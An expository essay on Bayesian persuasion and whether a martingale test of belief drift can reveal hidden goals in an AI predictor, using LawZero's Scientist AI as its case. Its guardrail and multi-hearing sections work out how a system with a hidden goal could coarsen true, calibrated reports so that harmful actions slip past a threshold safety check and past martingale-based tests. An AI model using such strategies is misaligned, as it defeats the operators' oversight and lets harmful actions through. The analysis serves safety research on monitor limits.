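# Bayesian persuasion and the limits of the martingale test for hidden goals

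## The martingale property and why it looks like a test for goals

A martingale is a changing quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the standard example. The beliefs of a rational person behave the same way. If someone thinks today that a claim is 30% likely, the probabilities they might assign to it tomorrow, weighted by how likely they think each one is, must average 30%. Evidence can move the belief a long way up or down, but the person must expect the average change to be zero.

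The martingale property may be useful in AI safety. Some researchers worry that an AI system could acquire a goal that nobody gave it and slant its answers to serve that goal. If honest information never moves a listener's beliefs in a way the listener could have predicted, then a predictable movement looks like evidence of steering. A statistical check for such movement, called the martingale test, would not need access to the inside of the system. How much the test can establish depends on how far a system can steer people while telling them only the truth. Bayesian persuasion, the branch of economics that studies how to influence what people do by choosing what to reveal to them, addresses this question.

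### A medical test in numbers

Suppose a doctor tests a patient for a disease. Economists call the unknown fact, whether the patient has the disease, the state. The probability the doctor gives the disease is the prior before the test and the posterior after seeing the result. The result, positive or negative, is a message, and the signal is the rule that fixes how likely each message is in each state. The person whose belief changes, here the doctor, is the listener.

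*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have and a test that comes back positive for 95% of the ill and 5% of the healthy. Among 10,000 patients, 95 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy would test positive.

| Message | Patients who get it | Of these, ill | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 590 | 95 | 16.1% |
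| Negative | 9,410 | 5 | 0.05% |

Before the result arrives, the doctor has a 5.9% chance of ending up with a posterior of 16.1% and a 94.1% chance of ending up with one of 0.05%. The weighted average is 0.0095 + 0.0005 = 0.01, which is the prior.

The numbers had to come out that way. Write A for the claim and m for a message. The expected posterior is the sum, over all messages, of P(m) × P(A | m). Each product is just the probability that A is true and m arrives. Exactly one message arrives, so these joint probabilities add up to the whole probability of A:

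Σ P(m) × P(A | m) = Σ P(A and m) = P(A)

This is the law of total probability, and nothing else goes into the proof. It holds for any signal, however noisy or lopsided.

Informal statements of the martingale property tend to claim too much. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models reason, first describes the property as the impossibility of predicting the direction of an update, but its formal definition requires only that the average change be zero. The doctor can predict the direction quite well. The probability of disease will fall by about one percentage point in 94% of cases and rise by fifteen in the other 6%, so the average change is zero.

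Two qualifications matter for anyone who wants to turn the property into a test. The first concerns timing. The property compares the listener's expected future belief with the belief supported by all the information the listener has now, including earlier messages. Once a patient has tested positive, the benchmark is 16.1% rather than 1%. A second, independent test would raise the doctor's belief to 78% if positive and return it to 1% if negative, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities after the first result, is again 16.1%. A tester who picked out the patients with a positive first result and compared their later posteriors with the original 1% would find a large upward movement caused by that selection.

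The other is that the average is taken using the listener's own probabilities. Suppose the doctor moves to a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease but goes on assuming 1%. Positive results now arrive 14% of the time instead of 5.9%, and the doctor's posteriors average 2.3%. An outside observer who counts cases sees the doctor's belief more than double on average, even though nobody is trying to influence it. The doctor did not expect this increase, and by the doctor's own probabilities the martingale property still holds exactly. A test based on observed frequencies is therefore only as good as the match between those frequencies and what the listener had reason to expect.

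### Expecting to change one's mind

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the same demand of a person's opinions about their own future opinions, in a 1984 paper called *Belief and the Will*. His reflection principle concerns what I should think now on the supposition that my probability for A will later be r. The answer is r:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

Averaging over every possible value of r recovers the martingale property. Someone who thinks a claim is 30% likely but expects to think it 40% likely next week breaks the rule. They already have a reason to revise their estimate and have not acted on it.

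The principle has well-known exceptions, and they explain why the martingale property looks like a test for goals. A person who plans to drink heavily tonight may foresee that by midnight they will feel sure they can drive safely. They should not adopt that confidence now, because it will come from alcohol and not from learning anything about their driving. When a person can foresee a drift in their own beliefs and still should not adopt it in advance, something other than evidence will cause the drift, and that could be a manipulative adviser.

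### A crude biased reporter

In a simple example, an AI system screens programs before release. The state is whether a program is harmless, and 30% of the programs it screens are harmless. Its analysis shows that half of the programs are harmful and leaves a 60% chance that each of the others is harmless. Honest reports of the probability that a program is harmless would therefore be 0 or 0.6, with an average of 0.3, which is the prior.

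If the system's goal is to get programs released, the most obvious way to pursue it is to add 0.1 to every report. Readers who take these reports at face value end up at 0.1 or 0.7. Their beliefs change by −0.2 or +0.4, an average of +0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

About 71 programs are enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 0.1. The average of n independent changes has a standard error of 0.3/√n, and a test at the conventional 5% level reports a drift when the average lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time (80% power), the true drift has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting 0.1 equal to 2.80 × 0.3/√n gives n ≈ 70.6. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the drift, so detecting a drift of 0.05 takes 283 cases and detecting one of 0.01 takes more than 7,000. Collecting either number is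 feasible for an AI system that answers questions all day.

The test is attractive because it requires a record of beliefs before and after, but not the truth about any single program, which may take years to emerge or may never emerge.

The example also makes the tester's job easier in two ways. First, the reporter is miscalibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often things turn out true. Only 60% of the programs it rates at 0.7 are harmless, so comparing forecasts with outcomes would also catch it wherever the truth eventually comes out. Second, the drift exists only because the readers are naive. A reader who knew about the habit would subtract 0.1 from each report and get 0 or 0.6, which would remove the drift. The test therefore detects a goal only when the system pursues it by misstating probabilities to people who do not correct for it. It would miss a system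 that serves a goal by choosing which true, calibrated messages to send.

### Who would want such a test

An obvious candidate is LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing a design called Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a safer alternative to AI agents that plan and act on their own.

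The design's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an answer of 0.05. This number is meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior, obtained by starting with a broad prior over possible causal explanations of the world and conditioning on a fixed body of data. The data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the Predictor learns to explain what people write and has less incentive to imitate it or the aims behind it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to those as well.

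Separate code, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, determines which answers to release. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer. The safety check therefore relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. If the Predictor had a goal, it could understate the harm on exactly the questions where releasing the answer would serve that goal.

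LawZero calls the Predictor "disinterested" because it is supposed to have no stake in what its predictions bring about. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains having a stake in terms of goal-directedness. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. An accurate predictor can still have such preferences. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast the result of a World Cup match. He can ensure his forecast is accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing to lose.

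Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published the formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in July 2026. They trace the main dangers of advanced AI to what they call implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and that may not show in the system's stated outputs. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the argument is intentionally limited to the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals, and excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agents built on top of the Predictor.

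Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm, because such a Predictor would have to understate risk on many separate questions in a coordinated way. Their upper bound on the probability is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error before training starts, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. As an example, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that does severe harm only if the Predictor wrongly passes 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the probability is 10 to the power of −20,000.

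They call that figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. The caution is needed because a hidden goal would make the errors occur together. The paper also acknowledges that the two quantities in the bound cannot be computed directly in practice. Its main safeguard is consequence-invariance, a constraint on training that it presents as a specification and not as a practical test of outputs. Someone deciding whether to trust a finished Predictor would therefore want a check that uses only its answers. Since the Predictor is meant to report a Bayesian posterior, a natural check is whether its answers have a property that every Bayesian posterior must have.

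### Two things one could test

The martingale property could apply to the Predictor's own successive reports or to the beliefs of the people who read them. Testing one can give a different result from testing the other, even one with the opposite sign.

The reports are easy to test, and no patients need to take part. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so "successive" reports here are answers to the same question with more information in the query. A tester can ask for the probability of disease, the probability of a positive result, and the probability of disease given each result, then check that the weighted average of the probabilities given each result equals the initial probability of disease. But this only checks whether the numbers are consistent, and consistent numbers can still be slanted. Suppose the crude reporter also adds 0.1 to the figure it gives before any analysis.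 Its reports then start at 0.4 and move to 0.1 or 0.7, which average 0.4. The reporter passes the test, but readers who start from the true base rate of 0.3 raise their estimates on average.

An example in Fornasiere and colleagues provides another slanted predictor. They count a classifier as having a preference if its designers give errors on one class double weight in training. If that class is "harmless", the classifier does best in training by doubling the odds of harmlessness. On the same programs as before, it would report a 0.46 probability of harmlessness before the analysis and either 0 or 0.75 after it, for an average of 0.375. Its reports therefore drift down on average, while readers who begin at 0.3 and adopt its final report drift up.

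Most published work tests a model's own reports to find out whether language models reason like Bayesians. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, motivate their version with a drug trial of 100 patients in which half the results are in. A model can predict the next patient's result directly, or it can first invent results for other missing patients and then predict. The invented results add no information, so the two predictions should agree on average. In experiments on simple synthetic data, they found violations in certain settings, using models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had the small model Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. *Position* (2025),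 a paper on networks that learn to imitate Bayesian prediction, reports a similar pattern, with a slight violation in the first few steps and stability afterwards. These experiments gave the models no outcome to aim for, so drift in a model's reports can occur without a goal behind it.

He et al. come closest to a general-purpose test. They took the beliefs a model expressed at the start and end of its reasoning, had a second model score both between 0 and 1, and fitted a line that uses the starting belief to predict the change in belief. The slope of this line is their Martingale Score. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, which they call belief entrenchment. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were also associated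 with less accurate forecasts, which is some evidence that the score tracks a real fault in reasoning.

The score would need to be changed to detect goals. The crude reporter adds the same 0.1 whatever the starting belief, which leaves the slope at zero and moves only the line's intercept, which the score does not include. Measurement error also distorts the slope. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the property to AI agents that plan experiments, warns that noisy estimates of belief bias such statistics. An overestimate of the starting belief makes the later change look too low by the same amount. If true beliefs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfect Bayesian would show a slope of −0.1, about as large as many of the scores He and colleagues report, but with the opposite sign.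 Noise that is zero on average does not bias the average change, so the average change is a better place to start when looking for a push in one direction.

The closest work on readers' beliefs comes from research on manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering of a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. It cites earlier experiments in which agents with hidden incentives produced measurable short-term changes in users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations, and it uses the size of the shift to judge whether a warning interface protects people. Good advice also shifts beliefs, so a shift alone doesn't violate the martingale property. Testing for a violation would require averaging the shifts over many conversations and checking whether they lean in a direction the users could have predicted.

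None of these works proposes the martingale test for finding hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest a different check, an adversarial search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error. He and colleagues suggest only that their score could help evaluate sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The idea that drift might reveal a goal is an inference from the theory of Bayesian belief.

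## How true messages can produce any spread of beliefs with the right average

The crude reporter added 0.1 to every probability, and its readers' average belief rose by 0.1. A more careful system would look for ways to influence readers without changing their average belief. It has many options, because for any set of posteriors whose frequency-weighted average is the prior, some signal produces those posteriors at those frequencies using only true messages.

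*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calls a spread of posteriors "Bayes plausible" if its average equals the prior. For any such spread, there is a signal that produces it. Game theorists call this result the splitting lemma because the signal splits one prior into several posteriors. Since every signal also obeys the martingale property, Bayes' rule fixes only the average of a listener's posteriors.

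### Building the signal backwards

Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.3, and a sender wants the listener to believe it with probability 0.1 in 50% of cases, 0.4 in 40% and 0.9 in 10%. The average belief is 0.05 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.3, which equals the prior, so the spread is Bayes plausible. To find the signal, imagine 1,000 cases, with the claim true in 300 of them. The message that leads to a posterior of 0.1 goes out in 500 cases, and the claim must be true in 10% of those, so the sender uses it in 50 true cases and 450 false ones. The same calculation gives the counts for the other two messages.

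| Intended posterior | Cases | True | False | Chance of this message if true | Chance if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 450 | 16.7% | 64.3% |
| 0.4 | 400 | 160 | 240 | 53.3% | 34.3% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 30.0% | 1.4% |

The plan uses 300 true cases and 700 false ones, which is how many there are. The number of true cases a plan needs is always 1,000 times its average posterior, so it matches the number available whenever that average equals the prior. A plan with an average posterior of 0.35 would need 350 true cases, but there are only 300.

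The general proof follows the same steps. Write p(w) for the prior probability of state w, f(s) for the intended frequency of message s, and q(w | s) for the posterior that s should produce. In state w, send message s with probability

π(s | w) = q(w | s) × f(s) / p(w)

The rule is a valid signal because these numbers are never negative and, for each state, sum to 1 over the messages. They sum to 1 because, under Bayes plausibility, q(w | s) × f(s) summed over s equals p(w), and dividing by p(w) gives 1.

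It remains to check what a listener concludes from it. The probability that w is the state and s goes out is p(w) × π(s | w) = q(w | s) × f(s). Adding this up over all the states gives f(s), since the posterior probabilities after any message sum to one. Each message therefore has its intended frequency, and Bayes' rule returns the intended posterior:

P(w | s) = q(w | s) × f(s) / f(s) = q(w | s)

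The formula fails only for a state with a prior of zero. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) points out that the signal for such a state can be anything, because the state never occurs.

The messages could be the numbers 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Each would be calibrated, so the claim would be true in 40% of the cases that get the message 0.4. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that any belief a listener reaches by Bayes' rule is calibrated in this way. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would have caught the crude reporter, but it would show nothing wrong here.

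### What the sender has to know

The construction needs a way to pick 160 of the 300 true cases for the middle message. A random number would work, and so would any detail of the case unrelated to the claim. In Kamenica's example, a school that wants to blur its grades lets attendance affect them.

The construction also assumes that the sender can tell true cases from false ones, which real systems often can't do. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle this by redefining the state as the most detailed finding the sender could make, and the proof then holds for beliefs about that finding. Beliefs about the original claim are limited by what full disclosure would produce. Full disclosure means reporting the belief that all of the sender's information supports, and it gives the listener's beliefs a certain spread. The sender can produce any mean-preserving contraction of that spread, and no other spread.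 A mean-preserving contraction has the same average and is no more dispersed. Formally, no convex function has a higher average under the contraction than under the original.

Sinander (2026), in *Not Strassen's theorem*, proves the underlying result in full and traces versions of it back to a 1929 paper by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya. The title corrects the attribution of the result to Volker Strassen. His 1965 theorem doesn't fit this setting because it would let the sender choose the state of the world as well as the signal, when a sender can choose only the signal.

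The screening system in the earlier example had honest reports of 0 or 0.6. It could give readers any spread of beliefs between 0 and 0.6 that averages 0.3, but none of its true messages could raise a reader's belief to 0.7.

*Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) shows that when there are several listeners, the right average for each one does not guarantee that true messages can produce their beliefs together. A sender cannot make one listener certain of a claim whenever another is certain that it is false, since one of them would have received a false message. If the claim starts out at 50%, the covariance between two listeners' posteriors can go no lower than −1/32, whereas it could reach −1/4 if only each listener's average mattered. Each listener's beliefs can still have any Bayes-plausible spread, and a test that looks at one listener at a time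 checks only that individual spread.

### Where the result comes from

David Blackwell found a version of the result in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), while studying when one statistical experiment is more informative than another. He replaced each experiment with a standard one whose outcome is a list of probabilities for the N possible states. In modern terms, the list is the posterior of someone who began by thinking all the states equally likely. He then observed that the standard experiments correspond to the probability distributions over such lists whose mean is (1/N, ..., 1/N), which is the splitting result for a uniform prior.

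The next version came out of Cold War work for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which between 1966 and 1968 employed a group of economists that included Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns. According to Kamenica, one worry was that American tactics at a series of arms control conferences might reveal something about the American arsenal to the Russians. Aumann and Maschler modelled this as a game that two players repeat forever. Only one of them knows which of two games they are playing, and the other has to infer it from that player's moves. Aumann and Maschler reduced the question of how much the informed player should reveal to one about splitting a prior, and found a general way to answer it.

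Aumann and Maschler's reports appeared as a book in 1995, and for decades researchers used their method to study repeated games. Kamenica and Gentzkow applied it to settings in which one person openly designs the information another will see. A large literature followed, on topics including grading, bank stress tests and medical trials.

At about the same time, Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv were studying whether an experimenter who records how people's beliefs change can tell if the sequence is consistent with Bayes' rule. Shmaya and Yariv (2016) conclude in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* that "anything goes" unless something restricts what the subjects believe about the experiment. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, states their condition for consistency more exactly. The prior must lie strictly inside the range of the posteriors, but it need not be their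 average.

Suppose people start with a belief of 0.3 and end at 0.2 or 0.6 equally often, for an average of 0.4. They could still be perfect Bayesians who, like the doctor who moved to a new clinic, were wrong about how often each message would arrive. If they had expected to end at 0.2 three times in four, their expected posterior would have been 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, which matches their starting belief. Molavi shows that if people may also have expected messages that never came, any spread of posteriors is consistent with Bayes' rule, provided there are finitely many states and the prior gives each a positive probability. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that listeners are right about how often each message arrives, and the examples below use the same assumption.

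### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. She and the prosecutor both start out believing that the probability of guilt is 0.3.

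The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The law then requires him to report the full results truthfully, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3 and she acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. An honest prosecutor can win more convictions than that, even from a rational judge.

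Liang explains the prosecutor's strategy by sorting ten defendants into two bins. Under full disclosure, the "convict" bin holds the three guilty defendants and the "acquit" bin holds the seven innocent ones. If the prosecutor moves one innocent defendant into the convict bin, three of the four people in it are guilty, and the judge still convicts them all. Moving a second lowers the guilty share to three in five, and a third lowers it to three in six, or exactly 50%, which is still enough to convict. A fourth would lower it to 43%, and the judge would acquit the whole bin. So the prosecutor stops at three and gets six convictions out of ten.

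In terms of the splitting result, he wants posteriors of 0 and 0.5. For these to average 0.3, the posterior of 0.5 must occur 60% of the time. The formula then gives the signal:

- A guilty defendant gets the message "guilty" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.
- An innocent defendant gets it with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, and "innocent" with probability 4/7.

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. She also knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent. Her belief that a defendant is guilty rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in 60% of cases and falls from 0.3 to 0 in the other 40%. The average change is 0.12 − 0.12 = 0, so her beliefs pass the martingale test.

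The judge also gains nothing from the evidence. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right about 70 of every 100 defendants. With the prosecutor's investigation, she rightly acquits 40 and rightly convicts 30, so she is still right about 70, whereas full disclosure would make her right about all 100.

Two features of this solution recur in other cases. First, when the judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent. If the acquit bin held any guilty defendants, the prosecutor could move them to the convict bin, which would add convictions and strengthen the case against everyone else there. Second, when she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If the evidence were any stronger, the prosecutor could add more innocent defendants to the convict bin and she would still convict.

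### A guardrail with a threshold

The same arithmetic applies to an automatic safety check like LawZero's Scaffold. Suppose the check blocks any action that the AI system rates as having a 0.2 or higher probability of harm. Of 1,000 proposed actions, 300 are harmful, and the system can tell which. With no information about which actions are harmful, the probability of harm is 0.3 for each, so the check would block all 1,000.

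An honest system reports 0 or 1. The code lets through the 700 harmless actions and none of the harmful ones.

A persuader is a system that picks its signal to serve a goal while keeping every message true and calibrated. If its goal is to get actions approved, it should aim for posteriors of just under 0.2 and 1. Treating "just under 0.2" as 0.2, the share x of actions with the lower posterior has to satisfy 0.2x + (1 − x) = 0.3, so x = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. It can reach this by giving the same low estimate to all 700 harmless actions and to about 175 of the harmful ones. The remaining 125 get an estimate of 1, and the code blocks them. (With whole numbers the persuader has to stop at 174, since 175 out of 875 is exactly 0.2.)

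The code now lets through about 87.5% of all actions, including about 58% of the harmful ones. Someone checking the estimates would find no error, because roughly one in five of the actions rated just under 0.2 is harmful, matching their rating, and every action rated 1 is harmful. The average estimate is 0.3, the true base rate.

The system has coarsened its information, which means it has merged cases it can tell apart into one message. It can identify the 174 harmful actions among those it passes, but it puts them in a group whose average risk is acceptable. An outside observer can't distinguish it from a system that can't tell those 174 actions from the harmless ones.

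Like the judge, the operator gets almost no benefit from the persuader's information, even if every action that passes stays within the 20% risk accepted by whoever set the threshold at 0.2. That threshold makes sense if one harmful action does four times as much damage as one harmless action does good. On that scale, full disclosure is worth 700 and blocking everything is worth 0. The persuader's signal is worth about 700 − 4 × 175, which is also 0.

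A lower threshold reduces the damage. If the threshold t is below the prior p, the persuader can get a share (1 − p)/(1 − t) of all actions through, and a fraction t of those are harmful.

| Threshold | Actions let through | Share of harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.5% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 77.8% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 73.7% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 70.7% | 2% |
| Full disclosure, any of these thresholds | 70% | 0% |

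A strict threshold can block every action when an honest system is unsure. Suppose the system's best analysis puts the chance of harm at 0.05 for two thirds of actions and at 0.8 for the rest, which again averages 0.3. With a threshold of 0.05, the code would block everything, even if the system reported honestly. With a threshold of 0.2, honest reports would let through two thirds of actions, including 11% of the harmful ones. The same imperfect knowledge would hardly limit a persuader. It could merge all of the 0.05 actions with just under half of the 0.8 actions, keeping the group's average risk just below 0.2. About 83% of actions would then get through, including about 56% of the harmful ones.

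### The general solution on a graph

Aumann and Maschler's method finds the best signal for any goal, and with two states it needs only a graph. The horizontal axis shows the listener's belief, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the persuader's expected payoff at that belief. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, so the payoff is 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1 and stays there.

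A straight line between two points on the graph, one on each side of the prior, represents a signal that produces two possible posteriors, given by the points' horizontal positions. The line's height at the prior is the persuader's average payoff from that signal, because the frequencies that make the posteriors average to the prior also make the payoffs average to that height. The persuader therefore looks for the line that is highest at the prior.

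For the prosecutor, that line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at 0.3 is 0.6. Full disclosure gives the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), whose height at 0.3 is only 0.3. The guardrail's graph has a height of 1 for beliefs under 0.2 and 0 for beliefs of 0.2 or higher. Its best line runs from (0.2, 1) to (1, 0), and its height at 0.3 is 0.875. Full disclosure gives the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), whose height at 0.3 is 0.7.

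Doing this for every prior traces out a curve called the concave closure. It is the lowest curve that never goes below the original graph and never bends upwards, like a string pulled tight over the top. The prosecutor's closure rises in a straight line from 0 to a height of 1 at a belief of 0.5 and is flat after that. No signal can give an average payoff above the closure's height at the prior, because the payoff at each posterior is at most the closure's height there, and the average height of a concave curve at several points is at most its height at their average, which here is the prior.

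A persuader also doesn't need many messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it can merge all the messages that lead to the same action into a single recommendation, which a rational listener will follow. With two states, two posteriors are always enough for the best result.

With more than three states, the graph can't be drawn, and the exact optimum can be very hard to find. Kamenica reports a proof by Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu that computing the persuader's best payoff is #P-hard in general, which means it is thought to have no efficient solution. Dughmi and Xu also found an efficient way to get close to that payoff if the listener tolerates recommendations very slightly worse than the best action, so the difficulty of the exact problem gives the listener little protection.

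### When persuasion gains nothing

A persuader gains from sending information only where the concave closure is higher than the original graph. If the judge's prior were 0.5 or more, she would convict everyone without any evidence, and the prosecutor couldn't improve on that. But this gain is measured against sending no information, which can itself be harmful. If only 10% of proposed actions were harmful, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would let every action through by default. The persuader would have nothing to gain from an elaborate signal, so it would report 0.1 every time and every harmful action would pass.

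Persuasion also doesn't help when the payoff is a linear function of the listener's belief. Suppose the judge, instead of convicting or acquitting, set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, and the prosecutor wanted fines to be as high as possible. Whatever he investigated, the average fine would correspond to a probability of 0.3. Likewise, a system whose only goal is to raise a listener's average belief can't do so with true messages. It has to misstate something, as the crude reporter did, and the martingale test can then detect the drift.

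When the payoff is a curved function of the listener's belief, the persuader's best strategy depends on which way the curve bends. If the payoff is the square root of the belief, silence at a prior of 0.3 yields 0.55 and full disclosure yields an average of only 0.3, so the persuader does best to reveal nothing. If the payoff is the square of the belief, silence yields 0.09 and full disclosure still averages 0.3, so the persuader does best to reveal everything. A persuader with a hidden goal of this second kind would withhold no information from the listener.

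Liang gives another case as an exercise, where the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. Information can only help a listener who uses it rationally, so it can only hurt the persuader, who stays silent. The prosecutor, however, agrees with the judge about convicting the guilty. That shared interest gives her a reason to act on his evidence, and he uses it to get innocent people convicted as well.

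These exceptions matter less when the listener picks from a short list of actions, such as "allow" and "block". Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the list is finite and there is any information the persuader would want to share, the persuader gains from persuasion at almost every prior. Small changes in belief don't change the listener's default action, so the persuader can move the belief slightly in the wrong direction most of the time without affecting the action, in exchange for an occasional large move that changes it.

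### How often a persuader can succeed

The martingale property does put a ceiling on all this. Suppose a listener acts once their belief in a claim reaches t, and the prior p is lower than that. The posteriors average p. The ones that reach t contribute at least t times their frequency to that average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So

p ≥ t × P(belief reaches t), and therefore P(belief reaches t) ≤ p/t

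This is Markov's inequality applied to beliefs. A persuader who knows the state reaches the ceiling by producing only the posteriors 0 and t, because any posterior above t or between 0 and t would lower the chance of reaching t. The prosecutor's 60% is 0.3/0.5. For the guardrail, the same bound applies to the claim that an action is harmless, whose probability must rise from a prior of 0.7 to above 0.8. The ceiling is 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%, but the persuader can only get arbitrarily close to it, because a harm estimate of exactly 0.2 gets an action blocked.

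Full disclosure would convince the listener in a share p of cases, where p is the prior probability of the claim. A persuader can multiply that share by at most 1/t, where t is how probable the listener must find the claim before acting. At a threshold of 0.5, the persuader can double the share. If 30% of defendants are guilty, a judge who wanted to be 95% sure before convicting would convict at most 31.6% of defendants. For a claim with a prior of 1%, true messages can make a listener think it more likely than not in at most 2% of cases. A persuader therefore gains much less over full disclosure when listeners demand strong evidence than when they act on a balance of probabilities.

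Lying wouldn't raise the ceiling against a rational listener who understands how the system behaves. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication, including those in which the sender can say anything without penalty. Deception beats the ceiling only with naive listeners like the crude reporter's, and then their average belief no longer matches the true rate. If the judge's belief reached 0.5 for 70% of defendants, her average belief would have to be at least 0.35, and a tester with enough cases would detect the drift from 0.3. At 60%, her average belief can stay at 0.3, so the tester would find no drift however many cases they collected.

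## Steering beliefs by choosing when to reveal and when to stop

The prosecutor in the last example sends the judge one message about each defendant. Most questions take longer to settle, and a listener's belief changes many times in the process. A tester who records every change has more data than one who compares only the first and last beliefs, and might hope to detect a persuader partway through.

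### Whole paths of belief

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) ruled this out in *Suspense and Surprise*, a study of how a mystery novelist or the designer of a sport should release information to keep a rational audience excited. In their model, a period has more suspense when the audience's next belief has a higher variance, and more surprise when the audience's belief has just moved further.

A sender can produce any Markov belief martingale, meaning one in which the chances of each possible next belief depend only on the current belief and the period. The proof applies the one-shot splitting result in every period, with the current belief as the prior. The same argument covers paths with memory if the sender lets its signals depend on everything that has happened so far.

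Suppose the prosecutor spreads his investigation over three hearings. Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty, and each hearing clears some of the innocent ones.

| Hearing | Innocent defendants cleared | Defendants left | Belief in guilt for those left | Chance that belief rises | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 0.333 | 90% | 0.033 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 150 | 750 | 0.400 | 83% | 0.067 | 0.333 |
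| 3 | 150 | 600 | 0.500 | 80% | 0.100 | 0.400 |

The judge convicts the remaining 600, as she did before. At each hearing her belief usually rises a little and occasionally drops to zero, and the average change is zero.

A more demanding test measures how much beliefs move. Successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so their average squares must add up to the average square of the total change. Averaged over all 1,000 defendants, the squared changes at the three hearings are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, which add up to 0.06. Over all three hearings, the judge's belief rises by 0.2 for 60% of defendants and falls by 0.3 for the other 40%, so the average square of the total change is 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06. The prosecutor therefore passes this test too. He would pass any test derived from the martingale property alone, because the judge's beliefs are a martingale.

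Some goals concern how beliefs change over time. Ely and colleagues show that a sender who wants to maximise suspense keeps it constant, using plot twists that become larger and rarer, and reveals the truth only in the final period. A system whose goal was to hold its users' attention could do the same. Its final answers would all be correct, so comparing them with the truth would not reveal this goal.

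### Ending an inquiry at the right moment

So far the sender has designed the evidence. A weaker prosecutor might control only when the hearing ends. Witnesses testify in public, and he learns each answer at the same moment as the judge.

The optional stopping theorem limits what he can do to her average belief. Suppose someone stops a martingale at a moment of their choosing, using only what has happened so far. Its expected value at that moment equals its starting value if at least one of these conditions holds:

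- There is a fixed limit on how long it can run.
- The expected running time is finite, and the expected size of the next step, given the past, never exceeds some fixed bound.
- The quantity stays within fixed bounds until it stops.

The conditions exclude a gambler with unlimited credit who bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin and quits once he is a dollar ahead. He is certain to get ahead eventually, so he wins a dollar on average even though the game is fair. But he has no time limit, his expected playing time is infinite, and his debts along the way have no bound. A belief always lies between 0 and 1, so the last condition holds and no stopping rule can change the judge's average belief.

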